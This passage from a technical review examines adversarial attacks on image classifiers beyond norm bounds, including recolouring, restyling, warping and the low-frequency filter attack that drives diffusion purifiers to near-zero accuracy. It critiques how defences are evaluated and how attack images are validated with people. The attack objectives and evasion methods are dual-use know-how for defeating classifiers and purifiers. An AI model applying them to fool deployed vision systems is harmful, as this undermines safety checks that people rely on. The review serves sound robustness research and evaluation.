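| 5-bit colour | 86.7% | 30.5% | 89.7% | 69.7% |
| 4-bit colour | 28.6% | 12.0% | 62.8% | 38.4% |
| Median filter, 2×2 pixels | 34.3% | 22.0% | 54.9% | 34.3% |
| Median filter, 3×3 pixels | 21.6% | 14.5% | 38.9% | 40.8% |
| Non-local means | 29.3% | 18.5% | 40.6% | 54.6% |
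| Adversarially trained ResNet | 19.3% | 19.5% | 27.4% | 31.9% |

The colour attack did best against JPEG and non-local means, as expected from the frequency argument, and the texture attack did best against colour-depth reduction. But the 2×2 median filter removed more colour attacks than texture attacks, and 4-bit colour restored the right label for most of the recoloured images, even though rounding should leave most of a broad colour change in place. Going outside the norm ball therefore helped these attackers, but the transformations still stopped some attacks.

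The size of the changes may explain why these attacks survive the defences as much as their smoothness does. The average L∞ change was about 0.05 for BIM and Carlini-Wagner, 0.20 for the texture attack and 0.45 for the colour attack. Larger changes were also harder to remove within the colour attack. Keeping the original colours in only one region of the picture, instead of eight, raised the share of adversarial images that survived JPEG compression from 38.2% to 52.3%.

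The untargeted results support the same conclusion. When any wrong label counted as a success, 78.5% of images from FGSM, the crudest of the standard pixel attacks, still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression, compared with 69.2% for the colour attack and 52.3% for the texture attack. These experiments are from 2019, and Bhattad and colleagues didn't optimise the images through the defences, so an adaptive attacker of any kind would do better, as BPDA did against JPEG inside the norm ball.

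### Guarantees that end at the ball's edge

A certified defence proves that no change within some radius can alter the label, so nobody can embarrass it with a better attack inside that radius. Randomised smoothing was the first to work on ImageNet. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the winning label takes a share $p$ of the noisy copies and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the guaranteed L2 radius is

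$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a label that wins 99% of the time, $R$ is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The guarantee covers only a small region. A 224×224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values, so brightening every value by one step out of 255, less than half a percent of the scale, produces an L2 change of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. That is already outside the guarantee. The classifier may well still label the brightened picture correctly, but the proof doesn't ensure it.

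Poursaeed and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 with $\sigma=0.5$ on StyleGAN pictures of cars and cats. The attack had changed broad style in 400 of the images and incidental detail in another 400. Accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on those with altered detail and 21.7% on those with altered style. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled an undefended classifier and did not try to get past the smoothing.

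They describe this as breaking certified defences, which is too strong, because the attack images were outside the certified radius and the guarantee still held. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the attack's effect. The classifier may be less accurate on generated pictures than on real ones, and the comparison gives no separate score for unaltered StyleGAN images. Even so, a user who took "certified" to mean safe against altered images in general would have been badly misled. PixelDP's 0.0% under the style attack supports this.

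### Diffusion-made images against a diffusion purifier

A purifier is meant to remove what its generative model can't reproduce, but attack images generated by a diffusion model are ones that such a model can produce. In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested this by passing images from several attacks through JPEG compression at quality 75 and through DiffPure. They had again made the images without regard to the defences.

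A momentum version of FGSM, which changes pixels directly, lost noticeably more of its success under DiffPure than the diffusion-made attacks did. Hu and colleagues' own attack, which steers a picture away from its correct label during denoising, usually lost only a little of its success under either DiffPure or JPEG compression. Against JPEG, it was the only attack that still succeeded more than 80% of the time when the target was the classifier used to build the images. Another diffusion attack, AdvDiff, became more successful after purification.

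That last result probably reflects damage by the purifier. AdvDiff's success rate was already low before purification, and DiffPure sometimes makes a classifier mislabel images that nobody has attacked. A third method, SD-NAE, also withstood purification well, but Hu and colleagues warn that SD-NAE may have changed what the picture showed. If a prompt asks for one animal and the image looks like another, the purifier has no error to correct.

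### Why smooth changes survive purification

An attacker doesn't need a diffusion model to exploit this. In the earlier example of DiffPure's noising step, a change of 8/255 became a shift of about 0.06. In a single pixel, noise with a standard deviation of 0.316 hides that shift.

Now suppose the attacker has shifted a whole patch of $n$ pixels by the same 0.06. Averaging the patch leaves the shift as it was, but the noise in the average shrinks by a factor of √n:

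$$\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{noise in the average}}=\frac{0.06\,\sqrt n}{0.316}$$

| Patch | Noise in the average | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.316 | 0.2 |
| 4×4 | 0.079 | 0.8 |
| 8×8 | 0.040 | 1.5 |
| 16×16 | 0.020 | 3.0 |

At 16×16, the shift is easy to distinguish from the noise, and a denoiser that uses the whole patch can recover it. If the attacker had raised half the pixels and lowered the other half in a checkerboard, the average shift would be zero and this measurement would not detect the attack.

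That is only half of the explanation, because the noise hides all patterns equally. Someone who knew the exact checkerboard could look for it and would find it just as easily as the uniform shift. The difference lies in what the denoiser has learned to expect. For each wave pattern in an image, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction

$$\frac{S}{S+N}$$

of the signal, where $S$ is how much that pattern varies among natural images and $N$ is the variance of the noise. Natural images vary far more in their slow patterns than in their finest ones. If $S$ is 99 times $N$, the denoiser keeps 99% of the change, and if $S$ is a ninth of $N$, it keeps 10%. A diffusion model is not linear, but it has learned from the same kind of images, so it should treat a slow shift in brightness as part of the scene and a checkerboard as noise.

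A smooth change of 8/255 is still inside the L∞ ball, so PGD can use it, yet purifiers keep some accuracy there. A change that survives purification doesn't help the attacker if it is too small to alter the label. Outside the ball, the attacker can make the change larger. A shift of 20/255 over the same 16×16 patch is about 7.5 standard deviations.

### The low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues used this idea to build an attack in *DiffBreak*, adapting a method for removing watermarks from images. The attack's main tool is a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a window around it. If the weights in a 3×3 window are equal, a 90-step rise in one pixel becomes a 10-step rise in each of nine pixels. The same averaging largely cancels a checkerboard pattern. Using one filter for the whole picture would only blur it, so the attack learns separate weights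 for every pixel and can alter some regions much more than others. It applies several of these filters in sequence, with windows of different shapes, and uses the colours of the original image to guide the averaging.

The attacker also adds a direct change $\delta$ to the pixels before filtering. If $F_\theta$ is the chain of filters with weights $\theta$, the search minimises

$$\ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)+c\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,F_\theta(x+\delta))-0.05,\;0\big)$$

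The first term falls as the purified image becomes less likely to receive its correct label $y$. The second is zero while the visual difference, measured by LPIPS, stays below 0.05. The attack discards any result above that threshold, so it has a hard limit on visual difference but not on pixel values. The label "low-frequency" is slightly imprecise, since softening an edge also changes fine detail.

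Kassis and colleagues ran the attack with exact gradients through the purifier and let the defence use a majority vote over many purifications. The table compares the result with their norm-bounded attack on the same classifiers, with bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier and classifier | Dataset | Clean | Norm-bounded | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
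| GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.19% | 16.80% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 77.02% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 77.34% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 75.00% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

With 256 test images per dataset, 0.39% is one image and 3.13% is eight. The ImageNet rows are the fairer comparison, because both attacks averaged each gradient over 16 purifications and faced a vote of eight. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency attack averaged over 128 purifications and faced a vote of 128, while the norm-bounded attack averaged over ten and faced a vote of ten. The larger vote should have helped the defence, but averaging over more purifications also gave the attacker better gradients.

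This is much stronger evidence than the older tests of JPEG and "Odds are Odd", because the attack was adaptive and the purifiers had kept meaningful accuracy against a careful attack inside the norm ball. But it covers only the two foundational purifiers, not the newer ones that optimise the image at test time. Wesego and Rooshenas have since rerun the low-frequency attack in their work on TARO.

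Attacks outside the norm ball did not always succeed. Kassis and colleagues also tried the flow attack, long the usual way to test purifiers outside the ball, and found that it couldn't beat the majority vote without visibly altering the picture. Adversarially training the classifier did not make up for the purifier's weakness. The low-frequency attack left DiffPure with 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the classifier was an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, compared with 2.73% for the ordinarily trained version.

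## Why tests outside the norm ball can still overstate robustness

Even a crude attack outside the norm ball reveals a weakness in the defence if it succeeds. If it fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor. Inside the ball, testers can at least run AutoAttack, an established package of attacks. There is no equally established package for attacks that warp, recolour or regenerate images, so testers choose the attack, its budget and the scoring themselves, and each choice can make a defence look stronger than it is.

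### Attack images made without the defence

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector, which examines a CLIP-style model's responses to 70 general prompts, scores very high on flow attacks. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10. The attacks in the top two rows targeted only the model's class labels, while those in the bottom row also targeted the detector.

| Test | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Flow |
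|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same attack | 0.9887 | 0.9959 | 0.9991 |
| Detector trained on PGD | – | 0.9035 | 0.9660 |
| Attack also targets the detector | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.769 |

The flow attack was the easiest of the three to detect when the attacker ignored the detector, but the hardest when the attacker targeted it. On STL-10, the detector's AUROC on the flow attack fell from 0.9948 to 0.841.

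A detector with an AUROC of 0.769 would catch only about 27% of attack images at a 5% false positive rate, if the scores of clean and attack images followed bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 0.987 corresponds to a detection rate of 93%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 92.85% in a PGD test with that AUROC, so the assumption is reasonable at least in that test.

The rows aren't perfectly comparable because the bottom one uses a slightly different version of the image encoder, and possibly a different number of images. The scores for PGD and Carlini-Wagner also fell, by about 16 and 21 points, so warping isn't the main cause of the drop. The main cause is probably the attack on the detector, but confirming that would require a test with the same encoder and images in both conditions. *FlowPure* (2025) takes this approach with a purifier, reporting results both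 for attackers who don't know about the purifier and for attackers who know everything.

Even 0.769 may overstate the detector's robustness. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that the attack includes "detector-aware optimization", but they don't give its objective, the weight on the detector's score or how it computes gradients through the detector. A badly balanced joint objective can waste most of the attacker's budget. The best of four older detectors tested under the same protocol reached only 0.651 on flow. The new detector's lead may be real, but it could also reflect a weaker attack, because the new detector is harder to optimise against. It combines 43 features from four versions of each image, while the older ones measure distances in a single feature space.

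The same problem affects tests of purifiers. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested a DiffPure-style purifier on attacks that alter an image's Fourier transform. The transform describes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attacker can rescale the magnitudes, shift the phases, change the pixels directly or combine these changes, and searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

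$$\lambda\,\ell_2(x',x)-\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

where $\ell_2$ measures the pixel change and CE is the classifier's error on the correct label $y$. (The printed formula has the opposite sign on the second term, which would help the classifier, but the text describes the version above.) The purifier appears nowhere in this objective. An attack on the whole system would replace $f(x')$ with $f(P(x'))$, where $P$ is the purifier. Amerehi and Healy instead finished the attack images first and purified them afterwards, which makes this a fixed-image test.

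| Classifier | Clean images, purified | Phase attack, no purifier | Phase attack, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.12% | 12.73% | 67.02% |
| ViT-B | 75.94% | 1.92% | 75.03% |
| Swin-B | 78.84% | 0.00% | 77.41% |

Purification removed nearly all of the damage, and the results for the other spectral changes were similar. This evidence supports only the claim that purification works when the attacker doesn't know about it, though Amerehi and Healy conclude that it is highly effective against varied and unseen attacks. When the attacker did know about it, the low-frequency attack from Kassis and colleagues reduced two DiffPure systems to 0% accuracy on ImageNet.

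Amerehi and Healy also report that purification beats adversarial training on these attacks, with an average accuracy of 66.21% for the ResNet-50 compared with 39.53%. The adversarially trained classifier normally scores 63.86%, and such small changes would be unlikely to lower its accuracy by 24 points unless the attack had used that classifier's gradients. If so, the attacker knew about the adversarial training but not about the purification.

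Dai, Wang and colleagues designed a purifier with attacks outside norm bounds in mind (*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, 2025). It blurs the image with a small averaging filter, then restores the detail with a diffusion model trained for super-resolution. An optional step fine-tunes that model to undo the blur. They tested the purifier on images from AdvDiff, an attack that steers a diffusion model towards images the classifier gets wrong.

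| Purifier | Dataset | Unattacked images | AdvDiff images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 95.42% | 21.56% |
| Blur and super-resolution | CIFAR-10 | 96.80% | 33.97% |
| The same, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | 96.92% | 37.66% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 91.48% | 24.82% |
| Blur and super-resolution | ImageNet | 97.83% | 42.21% |
| The same, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 97.55% | 43.09% |

The paper describes attacks that account for the purifier only when the changes are norm-bounded, so the AdvDiff images were probably made without accounting for it. The new purifier does better than DiffPure, but most of the images are still misclassified after purification, and an attacker who optimised through the purifier would probably lower accuracy further.

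The norm-bounded tests are also flawed, because the code for the blurring step blocks gradients from reaching the attacker. Dai and colleagues report this as a strength, but it is a simple form of gradient masking. An averaging filter is a weighted sum of pixels, so an attacker can rewrite it in a line or two of code and compute its exact gradient.

Fixed images can reveal a weakness without a stronger attack. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers made attack images without a norm bound on one model and showed them to others. A hardened Inception network mislabelled 25.7% of the images from an attack called SAE, and 39.8% when DiffPure processed the images first. DiffPure also raised the network's error rate on clean images from 6.8% to 15.4%, which accounts for more than half of the increase.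 The purifier therefore made this classifier worse against an attacker who had never seen either of them.

### Budgets in unknown units

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same limit, 0.04, for PGD and for their flow attack on CIFAR-10. For PGD, this means that no pixel value can change by more than 4% of the brightness scale, or about 10/255. For a flow attack, it limits how far pixels move, but the paper doesn't state the units, so the allowed distance is unclear.

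Common software for warping images measures position on a scale from −1 to 1, so the whole width of the picture is 2 units. On that scale, a limit of 0.04 is 2% of the width:

$$\frac{0.04}{2}\times 32 = 0.64\text{ pixels}$$

If the limit were in pixels instead, the attack would be far weaker. If brightness jumps from 50 to 200 between two neighbouring pixels, moving the edge by 0.64 pixels turns the 50 into 146, while moving it by 0.04 pixels turns it into 56. A horizontal shift of 0.04 pixels can change a value by at most 4% of the scale, because blending takes only 4% of the new value from the neighbour. A purely horizontal or vertical warp would then stay inside the same L∞ ball as PGD, and the test would barely leave the norm ball.

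The normalised scale is the more likely reading, and 0.64 pixels is twice the limit suggested by earlier work. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) proposed limiting the length of every displacement directly and found that a limit of 1% of the image size, or 0.32 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, balanced visual quality against the attack's effectiveness. But 0.64 pixels is still small compared with the changes people tolerate, since they would give a photograph of a ship the same label if it were shifted two pixels to the left.

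A penalty can make an attack's budget even harder to determine than unstated units do. Like the original flow attack, the spectral attack on the purifier had no fixed limit, so the search determined the size of the changes. Its penalty weight $\lambda$ was 50,000, and Amerehi and Healy had to magnify the resulting changes twentyfold to make them visible in print. The phase attack, limited only by the penalty, still left the unprotected ResNet-50 with 12.73% accuracy. A purifier that removes changes this faint may not remove larger ones that people would still accept.

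A tester can expose a small budget by reporting the largest and average displacement in pixels, then raising the limit in stages and plotting accuracy at each one. *Joint Adversarial Training* includes such a curve for a hardened classifier. A defence whose accuracy falls sharply just beyond the published limit is much less useful than one whose accuracy declines slowly, but readers can't tell the two apart from a single score.

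The tester should also report how often the attack fools the model with no defence in place. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no success rates, so it is unclear how many of their warped images were misclassified. Their attack may have been weak, because softmax confidence, a crude detector, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same images. This suggests that many warps left the model unsure of its answer, and an attacker who continued the attack could have made it confidently wrong.

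### Attacks that don't find what they are looking for

Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack against TARO-2-AA, their diffusion purifier combined with a second model trained on attack noise. TARO-2-AA kept 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0%. But the low-frequency attack, although designed to get past purifiers, apparently did less damage to TARO-2-AA than the standard norm-bounded PGD with EOT, which had reduced its accuracy to 86.91%.

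This would prove that the search had failed if the low-frequency attacker could also have chosen every image available to PGD. Write $A$ and $B$ for two sets of allowed images. If $A\subseteq B$, then

$$\text{true robust accuracy on } B\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy on } A$$

because an attacker with more choices can always use the old ones. Here neither set contains the other. PGD can add any pattern of noise up to 8/255 per pixel value, and the low-frequency attack as Kassis and colleagues defined it can make larger changes, but only through its filters and only if the visual difference stays small. TARO-2-AA could really be more robust to smooth changes than to noise. The scores are a warning sign and nothing more.

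These figures are also less precise than they look. The low-frequency test used 64 images in each of three trials. If no image appeared twice, 90.10% means 19 errors in 192 images, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%, a range that includes the PGD result.

The purifier's settings also differed between the two tests. For PGD, it adjusted the image with a step size of 0.1 and drew its noise levels at random from a fixed range. For the low-frequency attack, the step size was 0.02 and the noise level followed a set schedule down to zero. An operator has to choose one configuration before knowing which attack will come. Wesego and Rooshenas report only one norm-bounded attack, BPDA, on the configuration used for the low-frequency test. BPDA lowered accuracy from 92.88% on clean images to 92.49%. The low-frequency attack was stronger, but it lowered accuracy by only about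 three points.

CIFAR-10-C is a standard collection of test photographs damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. More worryingly, TARO-2-AA scored 81.1% on its elastically warped images, nine points lower than under the low-frequency attack, although the warps were not optimised to fool a classifier. The classifier in this test was different and scored only 82.9% on the same images without a purifier, and the warps may be larger than the attack's changes. Still, when random distortions do more harm than an optimised attack, the tester should check whether the attack is working.

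The paper also gives no score for plain TARO-2 under the low-frequency attack, though it lists the settings for that test. Plain TARO-2 is the version most likely to fail, because it lacks the model trained on attack noise and had already done poorly against the smoother changes of the L2 attack.

Several checks can show whether a search has failed:

- Run it on a defence that ought to break. The low-frequency attack passes this check, since it reduced DiffPure to 0%, but DiffPure has no inner optimisation loop to differentiate.
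- Start it from images that already fool the system, such as successful PGD images, and widen the allowed set so that it contains them. Accuracy can't then exceed the PGD result.
- Increase the budget until the original picture is no longer recognisable. If accuracy stays high, the attack is broken.
- Double the number of steps and see whether accuracy keeps falling. The test on TARO-2-AA stopped at 100.
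- Compare a direct attack with images made against another defence. Images made against DiffPure left TARO-2-AA with 94.7%, so attacking it directly did help, as it should.

Unreliable gradients can weaken an attack and make a defence look more robust than it is. *DiffAttack* attributes AutoAttack's failures against diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and all three affect non-norm attacks in the same way. Wesego and Rooshenas say that their AutoAttack test computed gradients through the whole optimisation, but they don't say so for the low-frequency test. Their correction of the CLIPure results shows how much the gradient computation can matter.

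### Traces of the image generator

A style attack passes the image through a decoder, a flow attack blends neighbouring pixels, and a diffusion attack redraws the image. Each process leaves traces even if the attacker makes no adversarial change. If the clean test images come straight from a dataset, a detector can score well by recognising these traces without detecting the adversarial change.

Imagine a detector with these results:

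| Images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5% |
| Style-attack images | 90% |
| Clean photographs passed through the same decoder | 85% |

The bottom row shows that the detector mostly detects the decoder, although the top two rows make it look excellent. It would reject harmless pictures that had been through similar software, such as a learned compressor, and an attacker could probably get past it with a decoder that left fewer traces. Testers can check for this without a new attack by passing clean images through the same process with the attack switched off and measuring how many the detector rejects.

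Xu and colleagues ran this control for classifiers. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs, on photographs redrawn with their style unchanged, and under the full style attack.

| Defence | Dataset | Original | Redrawn only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| PixelDP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
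| Feature denoising, targeted attack | ImageNet | 61.25% | 64.68% | 11.41% |

Redrawing reduced performance by at most one percentage point and sometimes improved it. The "Odds are Odd" detector's 0.04% detection rate on CIFAR-10 style images is hard to interpret without the same control. If it also flagged only 0.04% of redrawn photographs, the decoder alone would explain why it flagged so few style images. Traces left by the decoder can therefore make a detector look worse as well as better.

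A similar control might help explain the response-profile detector's near-perfect score on flow attacks. The blending in a flow attack softens the image slightly, and some jitter may remain from the random displacement field the attack starts with. The detector trained on these images alongside clean ones that hadn't been resampled, and its features include measures of how the model responds to a little extra blur or a small shift. It may therefore have learned to recognise resampling. A tester could check this by randomly warping clean images, keeping the ones that the model still labels correctly, and counting how many the detector rejects. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report this test.

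For attacks that generate whole pictures, the right baseline is an unattacked picture from the same generator. Dai and colleagues used this baseline in their ImageNet test of AdvDiff. Their purifier and classifier together scored 75.28% on real photographs but 97.83% on unattacked generated pictures, because the generator produces typical examples of each class. AdvDiff therefore seems to lower the score by 33 percentage points if the baseline is real photographs, but the drop is almost 56 points from the score on unattacked generated pictures.

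Their comparison with other purifiers has a related weakness. The AdvDiff images came from the same kind of diffusion model that the older purifiers use, while the new purifier uses a model trained for super-resolution. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the new purifier's advantage to this difference. An attacker could generate the images with the super-resolution model instead, so a fair test would try each purifier against images from both generators.

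### Adding up the results

Suppose an attacker makes three versions of each of 100 photographs: one warped, one recoloured and one restyled. All 300 images fool the classifier, and a detector catches 90 of the 100 images from each attack. The average detection rate is 90%, but the number of photographs safe from all three attacks could be anywhere from 70 to 90, depending on how much the misses overlap.

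| Photographs | Warp | Colour | Style | Safe from all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Missed | Caught | Caught | No |
| 11–20 | Caught | Missed | Caught | No |
| 21–30 | Caught | Caught | Missed | No |
| 31–100 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Yes |

An attacker who can try all three needs only one to work, so 70% of the photographs are safe. If the detector had missed the same ten photographs each time, 90% would be safe. In general, if attack $i$ gets past the whole system on a share $m_i$ of the images, the safe share lies between

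$$1-\sum_i m_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\max_i m_i$$

If a tester knows only each attack's overall success rate, the share of images that withstand every attack could be anywhere from 1 minus the sum of those rates (or zero, if the sum is more than 1) to 1 minus the highest rate. To find the actual share, the tester has to keep the result for every image under every attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far summarise their detector-aware test with a mean AUROC of 0.793 over PGD, Carlini-Wagner and flow, but an attacker would choose whichever attack worked best on each image.

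Their best scores raise another difficulty, because they come from a separate detector for each attack. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to run all five together and reject an image if any of them objected. If each wrongly rejected 5% of clean images and their mistakes were unrelated, the combined false-positive rate would be

$$1-0.95^5\approx 22.6\%$$

A fair test would fix one detector and one threshold, then use them for every attack.

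The last problem is that the detection rate also counts attack images that don't fool the classifier. In an invented example, an attacker alters 100 photographs without changing the label people would give any of them.

| | Caught | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Classifier still correct | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The detector caught 72 of the 100 images, but it missed 27 of the 60 that fooled the classifier, or 45%. Of the 72 it caught, 39 had not fooled the classifier and would have done no damage anyway. This could easily happen with warps, for instance if the attack stopped early on photographs that fooled the classifier and kept distorting the rest. The failed attempts would then be the most distorted and the easiest to catch.

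A paper could accurately report only the 72% or only the 45%, but the operator needs to know about the whole system's 27 failures.

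## Checking that attack images are valid

An attack image is a valid test of a classifier only if people would still give it the original label. Testers usually assume they would when the changes stay inside a small norm ball. Attacks that recolour or regenerate an image don't have that limit, so someone has to look at the results to check that the original label still applies.

Studies of attack images put three different questions to people, and papers often treat the answer to one as the answer to all of them:

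- What does the picture show?
- Does it look like a real photograph?
- Does it look as if somebody has modified it?

People can be asked whether an image looks real, whether it looks edited and what it shows, and the answers can differ. They may notice obvious editing and still recognise what a photograph shows. A diffusion model that alters a photograph of a dog might return a flawless picture of a wolf that looks real and unedited, but a classifier that labels it "wolf" has made no mistake. Only the answer about content determines whether an image is an adversarial example. The other two matter when the attacker has to get the image past a person.

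### Choosing the more realistic picture

Xu and colleagues tested the realism of their style attack by showing 110 participants 50 pairs of pictures, each an original and its restyled version, for three seconds per pair. Participants had to pick the realistic picture. Averaged over several strengths of the attack, they chose the restyled one 41.9% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that they saw no difference. Viewers would produce the 41.9% result if they recognised the original in about 16% of pairs and guessed in the rest.

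Xu and colleagues call the style attack largely imperceptible, which is fair for a three-second glance, but they didn't ask viewers what the pictures showed. The attack cut the accuracy of hardened classifiers to below 12%, a result that depends on the untested assumption that restyling didn't change the correct labels. This is plausible because the attack preserves the spatial pattern of each feature channel.

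### Asking for the label

Poursaeed and colleagues had three workers label each of 4,800 StyleGAN attack images, which covered ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats. The workers chose from a list of labels. Their majority answer matched the intended class for 98.7% of the images with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered incidental detail.

Invalid images can't explain the failure of the smoothed classifier, which labelled only 21.7% of 400 restyled car and cat pictures correctly. About 31 of the 2,400 style images failed the label check. If the 400 pictures came from that set, invalid images would account for less than 8 points of the 78.3% error rate, even if all 31 failures were among them.

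In a separate test, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated. They called 70.8% of the style images real, compared with 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN pictures. The attack therefore made generated pictures look only slightly less realistic.

Poursaeed and colleagues didn't report checking whether attacked faces still fit their original labels, although this check mattered most for faces. The classifier sorted faces by gender, and they noticed that the attack sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, so some viewers might agree with the classifier's new answer. The 83.6% accuracy on attacked faces after retraining is meaningful only if the original labels still fit.

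### SCOOTER's test of imperceptibility

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to find out whether attack images look modified. In six studies with 346 participants in total, they tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attack images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Six further images served as attention checks.

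With an ordinary significance test, a study can fail to find a difference simply because it has too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two groups differ and requires evidence that they don't. If $\Delta$ is the average rating of real photographs minus that of attack images, an attack passes only if the data support both

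$$\Delta>-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta<0.2$$

at the 5% significance level. A statistical model allows for the fact that different people rated different images.

The tolerance of 0.2 came from the first three studies. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each study and averaged each group's ratings of the real photographs. In the study with the widest spread, the overall average was 0.921 and the group averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, just under 0.2 either way. The tolerance therefore reflects noise in the ratings, not how much suspicion an attacker could raise and still succeed.

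| Attack | Type | Success rate | Real photographs | Attack images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

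All six attacks failed. The smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance, so a somewhat looser tolerance would not have changed the result. In a seventh study, an attack designed to transfer between classifiers had a gap of 1.01 and a success rate of only 3.6%.

In Fazlija and colleagues' results, the attacks that succeeded more often also tended to be easier to see. The rank correlation between success rate and visibility across all seven attacks is about 0.8, although the paper concludes that the two are unrelated. Seven attacks are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which small changes seldom fool.

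Selection also affects comparisons between attacks. People rated only images that had fooled the classifier, and SemanticAdv, which shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, fooled it on 14.2% of photographs. Its ratings may look better than cAdv's because they cover only the photographs on which a mild shift was enough. SemanticAdv did worse than cAdv when Xu and colleagues asked viewers to compare each with the style attack, using images made to fool an ordinary classifier. Viewers preferred the style images to SemanticAdv's by 79% to 20%, and to cAdv's by 67% to 33%.

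SCOOTER measures what alert viewers can detect. Participants responded to a recruitment notice about how good they were at detecting modified images, saw examples of editing in the instructions, and had to pass an entry test that screened out people who were bad at spotting it. Somebody scrolling through a shopping page would probably miss more edits.

The studies also left out the question about labels, although Fazlija and colleagues' own definition requires the label to stay the same. This omission matters most for ACA, which usually drew the main object abstractly. Of its rated images, 52.9% fooled all four other classifiers the team tried. This may be because the attack transfers well or because the object is no longer recognisable.

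### GPT-4o and automatic measures as substitutes

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a cheap first screen. They showed it one image at a time, with instructions like those given to the human raters. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 95.8% of real photographs. It gave a negative rating to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as probably real (0.50), while people leaned towards "modified" (−0.52). The screen is therefore an easy way to rule out a clumsy attack, but a pass is weak evidence that people would be fooled. A current model might do better, but a tester would have to compare its ratings with human ones again. Using such a model to check labels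 is also risky, because the attack may fool it too.

Fazlija and colleagues compared automatic quality scores with human ratings of images from six attacks. One standard score, which compares the features of a whole set of images with those of real photographs, ranked Natural Color Fool as the most realistic attack, although people found its images the easiest to spot. The study also tested 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, including LPIPS, and none tracked human ratings reliably across the attacks. The low-frequency attack on diffusion purifiers relies on an LPIPS limit to keep its changes small, so its near-total success would be more convincing if people checked that the altered images still match their labels.

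### Correcting the scores

Visibly altered images can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 attack images are visibly altered and 60 are subtle, and a detector catches 38 of the visibly altered ones and 24 of the subtle ones. It catches 62% of the images overall, but it would catch only 40% from an attacker who sent only subtle ones. The visibly altered images are still adversarial examples if people label them correctly, so the tester should keep them and report the two groups separately.

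If an attack changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits, the tester counts a reasonable answer as an error, which biases the result against the classifier. This happens even inside the norm ball. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined 2,629 AutoAttack images that fooled their best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, and judged 727 of them invalid for this reason.

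The test set has 10,000 images, so the uncorrected success rate is 26.3%. If $N$ is the number of images, $E$ the number of errors and $I$ the number of invalid images among those errors, removing the invalid images gives

$$\frac{E-I}{N-I}=\frac{2{,}629-727}{10{,}000-727}\approx 20.5\%$$

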